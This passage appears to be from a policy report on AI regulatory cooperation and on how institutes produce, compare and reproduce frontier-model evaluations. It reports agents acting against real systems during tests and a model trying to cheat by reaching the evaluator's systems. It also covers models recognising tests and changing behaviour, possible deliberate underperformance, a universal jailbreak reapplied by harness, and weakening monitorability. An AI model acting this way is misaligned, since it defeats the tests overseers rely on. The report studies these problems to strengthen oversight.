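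C's other firms face a different problem, because B might regulate the products they build on A's model but not the model itself. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose model and specialists that adapt it. A weak safety minimum for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe than no rule would, because the developer knows that the specialists must make up any shortfall and so spends less on safety. Suitable minimums for both the developer and the specialists can make the product safer and leave them all better off. The result is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown it in a real AI market, but B should consider it before placing the whole burden on firms such as the 300 in C that sell it products built on A's model.

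### Comparing the four options

According to the OECD, differing rules impose three costs on a firm: adapting the product, proving that it complies, and finding out what the rules are. The last cost is significant in AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites datasets that list more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and over 1,400 AI-related standards. Common rules, equivalence and accepting each other's tests differ in which of these costs they remove and in what governments give up in return.

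| Option | Duplicated cost | Room for local values | Loss of regulatory experiment | Danger of a race to weaker rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | Lowest, if one test also serves every member | Least | Greatest, since every member makes the same mistakes | Low afterwards, but members may agree on a weak rule at the start |
| Equivalence | Low for firms; governments pay to compare their systems | Moderate, since both rules remain but must meet B's aim | Small | Moderate, since A could loosen its rule after B's decision |
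| Acceptance of test results | Firms test once but must still meet each threshold | Large, since each state keeps its threshold | Small for thresholds, larger for test methods | Low for rules, though laboratories might compete by being lenient |
| Separate rules | Highest | Full | None | Low while each state controls its own market; excessive strictness is likelier |

A common rule suits severe harms that cross borders if the governments want roughly the same level of protection and the evidence is fairly settled. Few rules meet all these conditions. Sykes (1999), in *The (Limited) Role of Regulatory Harmonization in International Goods and Services Markets*, argues that tolerating differences within legal limits is generally better than harmonizing rules, except for technical compatibility. In AI, the exception might cover the file format of test records, since governments can share a format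 without agreeing on acceptable risk.

Lobbying is another reason for caution. Producers in different countries tend to share an interest in product standards that lower their costs. Maggi and Ossa (2023), in *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation*, found that international agreements on such standards deregulate too much if producer lobbies are strong enough. Maggi and Mrázová (2024), in *Harmonization...What Else?*, used a different model and found only limited support for the related fear that lobbying leads to harmful harmonisation. The question is unsettled, but Maggi and Ossa's result should worry negotiators most in a setting like frontier AI, where a handful of large developers have similar interests.

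Under equivalence, B examines A's system before accepting it and can withdraw its decision later, unlike under the mutual recognition of rules in Costinot's model. WTO members should consider granting equivalence under the agreement on technical barriers, but they need not do so. The OECD expects equivalence to work best in well-defined areas, such as organic food, and between countries with similar approaches. B would therefore do better to judge one risk at a time. For example, the EU might treat California's law as equivalent on biological weapons, but could hardly do so on large-scale manipulation, which the law does not cover.

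Accepting each other's test results makes sense when two governments want to measure the same thing but disagree about how much risk to allow. Governments already do this for products such as telecoms equipment. Suppose that, of the 40 that C's developer pays at full strictness, 10 goes on repeating tests that a competent laboratory in C has already run. If B accepts those results and keeps its rule at 1, the joint gain rises from 10 to 20. That is more than the 18 that B and C could reach by agreeing on the ideal strictness while still repeating the tests. If they did both, the best rule would be 0.7, which is stricter than the best rule when tests are repeated, and the gain would be 24.5.

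The calculation assumes that C's laboratory would catch the same dangers as B's. The OECD advises more rigid and costly checks for products that could do more damage, and B might reasonably repeat a few of the most important tests itself.

Separate rules are the sensible choice when values differ widely, trade is small, or nobody yet knows which approach works. If New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter than another state's, officials can compare the results, which they could not do under a single rule. Separate rules may also converge without a treaty, because firms prefer to make one version of a product. Maggi and Mrázová show that this convergence can be inefficient, and that an agreement might then help protect diversity.

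### Whether common rules would come too early

Many officials would object that frontier AI is changing too fast for any common rule. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. Developers increasingly improve models after the main training run, so a model can change after a regulator has classified it. In the year before the report came out in February 2026, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour.

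A fixed rule can do damage when the danger changes. In the invented case, suppose B and C sign a treaty that fixes s at 0.6, and models then become more dangerous, so that strictness is worth 140s − 50s² to B's users. The two countries' joint gain would now peak at 50, with s at 1, but the treaty limits it to 42. B acting alone would have chosen 1. If the danger had shrunk instead, so that strictness was worth 50s − 50s², the treaty would leave the two countries 12 worse off than no rule. National governments can also be slow, but each can correct a mistake without another's consent. In 1985, as Grossman and colleagues recount, the European Commission similarly argued that a strategy of pure harmonisation would be slow and inflexible and could stifle innovation.

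On the other side, the OECD considers co-operation particularly important for emerging technologies, because established rules are expensive to change. Once B has built a testing system around its own methods and firms have paid to satisfy it, B will be reluctant to replace it. This is a strong argument for agreeing early on how to run and record tests, but a much weaker one for fixing a threshold early, since a threshold depends on estimates of danger that the next generation of models may prove wrong.

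Governments can also write an agreement that allows for change, since nobody can write standards for products that do not exist yet. Battigalli and Maggi studied this problem and found that, under fairly weak conditions, the best agreement sets standards for existing products, forbids discrimination for all products, including future ones, and provides a procedure for settling disputes. States often leave even more open. Biffi (2025), in *Balancing Sovereignty and Cooperation*, uses "deferred contracting" to describe trade agreements that commit governments to dealing with regulatory barriers but are vague about how.

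A and B could begin such an agreement by accepting each other's results on a few well-understood tests, and each could still set and revise its own thresholds. C would benefit most from the ban on discrimination, provided that A and B extended it to firms from outside the agreement.

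## Producing test evidence that another country can use

If State A's institute tests A's model well and explains how it did so, State B may be able to rely on the result instead of repeating the tests. Suppose, in the invented case, A's institute gave the model 300 hacking tasks and reports that it solved 204 (68%), with a 95% margin of error of about 5.3 percentage points. B's officials did not watch the tests, so they have to judge from the report whether that figure accurately reflects the model's hacking ability.

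The closest thing to common instructions for producing such a report is *Best Practice*, guidance that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. It builds on AI 800-2, a draft from NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft is voluntary, is mainly for technical staff, and was open for comment until 31 March 2026. Both the guidance and the draft cover automated evaluations, in which evaluators give a model a set of tasks, and software, often another AI model, grades its answers.

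### Choosing what to measure

An evaluator should first write down why it is testing, because ranking two models is a different task from estimating how much one of them could help criminals. The French government's institute, whose advice AISI summarises, suggests asking which decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. A's institute may have run its 300 tasks to help A decide on export controls, so B should check that they also suit its own safety rule.

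The evaluator then defines exactly what it is measuring. "Hacking ability" is too vague, so the report could instead specify "the ability to break into a small company's network without human help", preferably adding that this excludes attacks on factory machinery. The Network also advises measuring separate skills separately. A model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly could have the same average score as a model with the opposite strengths, and B might be worried about only one of these models.

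The guidance assumes that evaluators will use an existing set of tasks, called a benchmark, and gives several reasons to reject one. A benchmark may test something merely related to the ability in question, as multiple-choice questions about hacking do, or it may be too easy. The longest task in AISI's own hacking tests takes a human expert 12 hours, which is too short to show where the newest models start to fail, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

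Contamination is another reason. A model may score well from memory if the tasks or answers were in its training data. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping tasks private, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen before. But private tasks are harder for a foreign government to check. The Network tells evaluators to read test items themselves where possible, and B's officials should ask to read at least a sample of A's test items.

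### Drawing out the model's ability

The protocol is the full set of procedures for choosing tasks, wording prompts, running the model and scoring its answers. The Network wants evaluators to score every model in the same way, but it allows more variation in prompts and settings because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

How flexible a test should be depends on what the evaluator wants to show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed when comparing models, and use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably put together when finding out what one model can do. B would want the first kind of test to compare A's model with one from C, and the second to judge how dangerous A's model could be.

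Much of the setup is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better at long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier steps and kept the relevant details. Results also depend on how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may read and write. When AISI raised a model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in tests on simulated networks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. ITPro reports that AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens in another series of tests to keep the results comparable.

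OpenAI concludes that an evaluator should report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget tried. The company has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but this advice would generally make those models look more dangerous.

Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until a model does well on certain tasks has partly fitted the prompts to those tasks. The Network calls failing to use separate data for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning the setup, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. These shares are a rule of thumb, since the number of tasks available for tuning is usually what matters.

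If A's institute had 1,200 tasks, it could explore with 5, tune on 895 and keep 300 for the reported score. If it had only 300 and kept a quarter of them, the reported score would be based on 75 tasks and the margin of error would double to about 10.6 points. B should therefore ask whether the 300 tasks were the whole benchmark or the part the institute held back.

### Running the tests and finding mistakes

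The Network advises starting with small runs to catch errors before spending the full budget. Evaluators should keep complete logs of the tested model's work, and of the grader's work if another model does the grading. They should also check a sample of the grades against human judgement. The logs need to show which company served the model, because the same model's capabilities can differ between providers, for example if one compresses it or limits how much text it can handle at once.

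Hacking tests also have to be safe to run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and that in a few runs the agents acted against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened access and added live monitoring, then resumed most testing around the start of October. Tighter access makes a test safer but less like a real attack, so scores from before and after such a change may not be comparable.

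Someone then has to read the transcripts, because an average can hide serious errors. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. A table of scores would have shown this only as a failed task.

### Three requirements in the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects the ability the evaluator meant to test and not a flaw in the test. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's staff then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts. Without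 those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

External validity means that a result holds outside the test. OpenAI researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real work with the company's coding tool, Codex. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A regulator who took the test score as the real rate would have underestimated how often each model respected warnings in real work.

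A result is reproducible if another evaluator who follows the same steps gets the same answer. OpenAI notes that changing the harness on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, changed both the score and the cost. Someone who knew only the names of the model and the benchmark could not reproduce either score. When METR moved its tests to new software and added tasks, it avoided this problem by announcing the change and testing models again under the new setup.

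### What a report should disclose

OpenAI's playbook lists what standards should require in a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so it proposes that each finding also state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. The table applies these ideas, and the Network's advice on records, to the invented result.

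| What to disclose | Entry in A's report (invented) | Mistake B might make without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The strongest hacking performance the institute could draw out | Using the score to rank A's model against others |
| Model version | September version, on the developer's own servers, highest reasoning setting, safeguards off | Applying the score to a later version |
| Tools | Command line and common hacking software; no internet access | Assuming that the model had everything an attacker has |
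| Test software | Name and version of the harness, with its code | Repeating the test with a different harness |
| Elicitation effort | 40 setups tried on 895 other tasks | Assuming that a weak score meant a weak model |
| Budget | 10 million tokens and one attempt per task; score still rising | Treating 68% as the most the model can do |
| Grading | Software checks whether the model has retrieved a hidden file | Missing that a model can find the file without breaking in |
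| Checks | Staff read 50 of the 204 successful transcripts and found cheating in 5, which remain in the score | Counting every success as genuine |
| Expiry | Lapses if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools | Relying on an outdated result |

A's institute could publish all of this without publishing the tasks. In an article that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency, except for details such as dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards. B might obtain some of the withheld material in confidence. C has no seat and will probably have to rely on what A publishes, so it benefits most from a full public list.

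### What the margin of error omits

The standard formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 300) = 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points, and so a range from 62.7% to 73.3%. If A's institute had drawn the 300 tasks at random from a very large stock, a range calculated this way would contain the model's average on the whole stock about 95% of the time. The margin allows for luck in the choice of tasks and in the model's one attempt at each.

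The margin of error also assumes that the tasks are independent. If they came in 30 groups of ten similar tasks, and results within each group had a correlation of 0.3, the true margin would be about 10 points. NIST's report AI 800-3 presents statistical methods that in many cases measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do, and illustrates them with results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks.

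Other errors would change the score itself. Staff found cheating in a tenth of the successes they read. If that rate holds for all 204 successes, about 20 are false and the real score is 61%, below the reported range. If 15 of the tasks were impossible because of missing files, the model solved 204 of the 285 solvable tasks, or 72%. With a budget of 100 million tokens, it might have solved 30 more tasks and scored 78%. Testing on four times as many tasks would halve the margin to 2.6 points but wouldn't correct any of these errors.

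The margin also does not measure how much each success would cost an attacker. OpenAI points out that a low success rate can still matter if repeated attempts are cheap, and suggests that reports consider the expected cost per success.

### What the guidance leaves out

The Network's guidance covers automated tests, mostly of capability. The members started with these tests because new evaluators will probably run them first. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, safeguards, propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) or human uplift. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, which NIST's draft partly covers in its section on analysis and reporting. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

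Many safety rules depend on these missing subjects. For example, B needs an uplift study to apply its invented rule on help with toxic chemicals. An uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only, say, internet search. A's institute could follow the Network's guidance fully and still produce no direct evidence on whether the model complies with B's rule.

The 300 hacking tasks are a borderline case because a model that uses tools over many steps is acting as an agent. The guidance says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but it refers evaluators elsewhere for the additional problems agents raise, such as isolating the test from other computers. AISI reports that the members will pay particular attention to agents in their next round of work.

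How much safeguard tests matter depends on how the developer supplies the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards, so a score with the safeguards off is a fair guide to the capabilities a determined user would have. With an online service, B also needs to know how hard the safeguards are to bypass. OpenAI's playbook describes how AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and then used Codex to build a harness that reapplied it throughout long hacking tasks. A test with simple prompts might have underestimated what an expert attacker could do.

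Propensities matter for rules about models that cause harm with little human control. The playbook leaves open how outside evaluators should test for them, so two governments that agreed to accept each other's propensity test results would have little common guidance on how to produce those results.

### Models that suspect a test

Behaviour is also hard to test because models increasingly recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster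 than AISI had expected.

A model may behave better than usual when there are signs that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

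OpenAI's study of warnings found a difference in the opposite direction. The models behaved worse in test cases than in real ones, even though they mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and only 4.6–23.5% of real ones. The researchers think that what a model believed the test was for mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of attempts where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. According to Infobae, the researchers cautioned that they matched the test cases to real ones only approximately and studied just six models.

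B therefore cannot correct for suspicion by subtracting a standard amount from every score. The results may still be useful for comparing models, because OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to behave better in real use. B could use such a test to decide which of two models to examine first, but it would have less justification for barring every model that scored below 60%.

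Capability tests have a related problem because a model could deliberately underperform. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks a model might do this to improve its chances of release or to avoid monitoring. More reassuringly, GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly when Apollo Research, another evaluator, led it to understand that high scores might block its deployment. But in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples, so OpenAI advises against drawing strong conclusions from the result.

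B should ask A's institute how often the model's reasoning mentioned being tested, and whether scores differed in those runs. A low figure would be only mildly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than the company believes. Logs of real use would be a better check, but the developer usually holds them, so B would have to negotiate for a sample.

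### Relying on an outside reviewer

Instead of examining test results itself, B might rely on an independent expert's review. For example, in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim in Anthropic's August 2026 report that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

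A foreign regulator who read only that METR agreed could easily misuse the finding. It applies to models that Anthropic had by July 2026, and the main reason for it weakens as models become more capable. B should ask for a new assessment when the next model arrives. METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Officials in B or C who had only the public version would have been too confident.

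B should also look at the terms of the review. METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The veto still matters to readers abroad, because they would never see a review that a developer had blocked.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the section on AI systems that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so the extra access may not explain the sharper finding. B would need to see both parts of the conclusion,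 since a rule might require action at the warning stage.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, which could make such differences visible. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. B could require reviewers to state the level of each review. It could also follow Brundage and colleagues' recommendation to accept the first level for frontier models in general while moving towards the second for the companies closest to the state of the art.

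## Checking that different institutes get the same result

State B's institute could also repeat A's hacking test. Suppose, still in the invented case, that A's institute shares its 300 tasks in confidence and B's institute runs the same model on them. The model solves 177 tasks (59%) in B's test, compared with 204 (68%) in A's. If B's safety rule applied to every model that scored above 65%, it would cover this model under A's result but not under B's. Before B relies on A's results, the two institutes need to show that they get about the same result on the same test.

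Laboratories in other fields use an interlaboratory comparison to check that they get the same result. To check laboratories that measure lead in drinking water, for example, an organiser fills bottles from one batch of water, sends them out with the same instructions, and compares the results. If each laboratory measures its water several times, the organiser can distinguish ordinary variation within a laboratory from a difference between laboratories. A laboratory whose result is far from the others then looks for the cause.

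In an AI comparison, the model corresponds to the water and the test protocol to the instructions. Two institutes that download the same weights start with identical samples, but two that use an online service may not, because the developer can change the model between their tests. Laboratories that share a faulty method will agree on a wrong number, whether they are testing water or AI.

### Whether the gap is real

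A's 68% is 9 percentage points higher than B's 59%. If the institutes had each drawn 300 different tasks at random from one large stock, A might have drawn easier ones by chance. The 95% margin of error for the gap would then be 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 300 + 0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 300) = 0.077, or 7.7 points, so the true gap could plausibly be between 1.3 and 16.7 points.

But both institutes used the same tasks, so neither had easier ones, and they can compare their results task by task.

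| Invented results | Solved in B's run | Not solved in B's run |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in A's run | 168 | 36 |
| Not solved in A's run | 9 | 87 |

The two runs had the same outcome on 255 tasks, so any evidence of a difference has to come from the other 45. If the two procedures were equally good at bringing out the model's ability, each of those 45 tasks would be as likely to favour B's run as A's. A fair coin tossed 45 times gives a split at least as uneven as 36 to 9 about once in 15,000 tries. If the two runs had used separate samples of tasks, luck alone would produce a gap of 9 points or more about once in 45 tries.

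The paired margin is 1.96 × √(36 + 9 − 27² ÷ 300) ÷ 300 = 0.043, or 4.3 points, so the plausible range narrows to between 4.7 and 13.3 points. As before, groups of similar tasks would widen it. B can now be confident that the two procedures differ, but it still does not know why or which score is the better guide.

### The 2024 pilot

Members of the International Network have run three joint exercises, and two members have since run another together. The models they tested are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the causes of disagreement would affect a test of any model.

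The first exercise, in October and November 2024, is the closest to the invented case. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their results on school maths problems and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

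| Institute | Maths score | Reading score | How it prompted the model on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The Singaporean and American institutes had given the model the same eight worked examples on the maths test, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The three teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much they let the model write while reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 6.3 points higher, with no change to the model.

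The institutes described the corrected results as aligned, but the British score was still 1.6 points below the American one. If the published margins are standard errors, as their size suggests, chance would usually produce a gap of no more than about 1.5 points. A paired comparison could have shown whether a small difference in method remained.

The institutes deliberately prompted the model differently on the reading test. The American team spent extra time improving its prompts and scored 9.4 points above the British team. Neither score was a mistake, but a government that received only one would not know how much it depended on the prompt. The American team changed both the instructions and the style of reasoning, so the scores cannot show which change mattered more. The institutes concluded that reporting a range of scores across several prompting strategies would describe a model better.

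The pilot also covered a multilingual benchmark in 14 languages, but only the American institute ran it. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap.

### Ten languages in February 2025

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards hold in different languages. Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea took part. For *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin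 tests on their own systems.

On average, one model responded acceptably to 85.1% of prompts and the other to 73.7%. A third model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked its grades. Singapore ran the main tests in every language, so the exercise provides more evidence about agreement between graders than between institutes.

The grader and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help, and the grader marked the answer acceptable because of the warning. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the grader caught only 41 of the 81 that the reviewers found unacceptable, and it raised no false alarms. An institute that relied on the grader would have reported a failure rate of about 10%, while the human reviewers found about 20%.

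Translation could change the test. An English prompt about forging someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds much more innocent. Laws also differed between countries. Canadian reviewers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt testing whether a model would help someone pirate it made no sense there. B and C could therefore run a faithful translation of A's test and still measure something different.

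In a separate part of the exercise, on hacking, Britain's institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a benchmark that France had built. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members agreed on prompts at the start and all used the same software tool, Inspect, to read the results. This saved much of the time that the pilot's teams had spent reconciling their methods afterwards. But because one institute ran every test, the members could not learn whether a second would have got the same scores.

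### Agents in July 2025 and 2026

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents and involved the same nine members. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because more parts can differ. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a larger system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation.

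*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in full. In the part that Singapore led, two models attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. The larger model behaved safely in 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14–35%. Two other models graded the attempts, and human reviewers disagreed with them in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. For instance, when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the reviewers failed it but some graders passed it. Reviewers also disagreed with each other on questions such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

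Institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU ran the hacking tests on two open-weight models, called E and F, using Cybench and an easier set of 79 tasks called Intercode. All three started from the same settings, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Model E solved about 68% of Intercode tasks but only about 11% of Cybench tasks, so an institute could have published either figure as its "hacking ability" if it didn't name the benchmark.

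Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant overall effect. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered Model E's score but not Model F's. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, reverses the two models, so a regulator who read only the summary would have adjusted the wrong score. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Institutes still have reason to consider the limit, since AISI's later tests found large gains with limits of up to 100 million tokens.

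Luck also played a large part. With the settings unchanged, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. So it is not surprising that the two runs in the invented case differ on 45 tasks, but the uneven split of 36 to 9 points to a real difference. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so A's and B's institutes would learn more from five attempts at each task than from one.

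Some failures came from faults in the tests rather than from the models. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed cases and 13% of Model E's. One Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required an online file that a person could open in an ordinary browser but the agents could not download, and both models failed that task all ten times. If institutes had shared these task files, their scores might have matched exactly and still been too low.

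Institutes in South Korea and Singapore agreed on 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks but built separate test environments, to see whether using different environments would affect the findings. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) announced the exercise in January. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three agents tested completed every task both correctly and safely.

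Each institute used another model to play the human user. Korea's agent had to call this simulated user as a tool, while Singapore's agent and simulated user took turns. The institutes deliberately kept such differences. A finding that appears in both environments is less likely to be an accident of one institute's software, but one that appears in only one environment could have several causes that the institutes would need to separate.

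The two institutes also split the grading of each task into 5 to 15 narrow yes-or-no questions. For example, a grader had to decide whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". Questions about actions the agent never reached did not count towards its safety score. An agent that often failed early could still score well on the few questions that remained, so the institutes also tracked how often questions dropped out. A's and B's institutes could adopt these practices without using the same software.

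### Tracing a gap to its cause

In the invented case, the institutes should start with checks that need no new test runs. A and B can each use their own grader to mark the other's saved transcripts. If both graders give 204 to A's run and 177 to B's, grading did not cause the gap.

Suppose the logs then show that A let the model use its tools 200 times per task, while B allowed only 50. B reruns the test with A's limit, changing nothing else, and the model solves 198 tasks. The gap shrinks from 27 tasks to 6, or 2 percentage points. Some of the improvement could be luck, so A should also try B's limit. If A's score then fell to about 177, the difference in limits would be the likely cause of most of the gap.

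The institutes still cannot say that their procedures are equivalent. If 16 tasks now favour A's run and 10 favour B's, the paired margin of error is 3.3 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 1.3 points in B's favour to 5.3 in A's. They would pass if they had agreed to accept any gap under 6 points, but with a limit of 4 points they would need more tasks or attempts. As with the method, they should choose the limit before either knows the result.

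The Network's July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends recording most of what the institutes would need to compare. It also suggests running a few tasks to detect a faulty copy of a model quickly, by checking whether the scores roughly match those published by the developer or others. The checklist combines this advice with lessons from the joint exercises.

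| What to compare | What the institutes should do | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Confirm the exact version, the company serving it and any compression; compare a few scores with published ones | Two providers can serve the same model with different abilities |
| Prompt | Exchange the full wording, including worked examples | Scores on the 2024 reading test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 |
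| Tools | List every tool, file and internet permission; check that each task is solvable | A wrong file name spoiled four of ten attempts in 2025 |
| Budget | Match limits on tokens, tool use and attempts; count how many runs reached a limit | Token limits were one cause of the 2024 maths gap |
| Grader | Mark each other's transcripts; have people check a sample without seeing the automatic grades | A grader missed 40 of 81 unacceptable answers in Japanese |
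| Language | Ask fluent speakers to check the translation and note which language the model answered in | "Forge" became "copy" in Malay |

Copying A's whole setup at once would have been faster than changing one item at a time, but B would have closed the gap without learning what caused it, and it might have returned with the next model.

### What members agreed in San Diego

The Network's members discussed common practice in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which they agreed:

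- Evaluators should state the purpose of a test before they develop or run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly.
- They should check the quality of both the design and the results, even when resources are short.
- A report should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation.
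- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Evaluators should estimate uncertainty and make tests resemble real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

A's and B's institutes could follow all eight consensus points and still get scores 9 points apart, because none of the eight sets a budget, a prompt or a grader. But they would have published enough to find out why the scores differed. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and adds that the American centre will keep advocating for US interests in the Network's discussions.

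Members left five questions open: whether an evaluation needs a risk model (an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm), what to do first when money and staff are short, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it. AISI reports that the French, Canadian and Singaporean institutes have since published papers on priorities, sharing and whole systems respectively, but each paper gives one institute's view. Template flexibility directly affects comparisons, because with a loose template A might leave out its tool budget, and B would have to ask for it.

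### Secret and dangerous tasks

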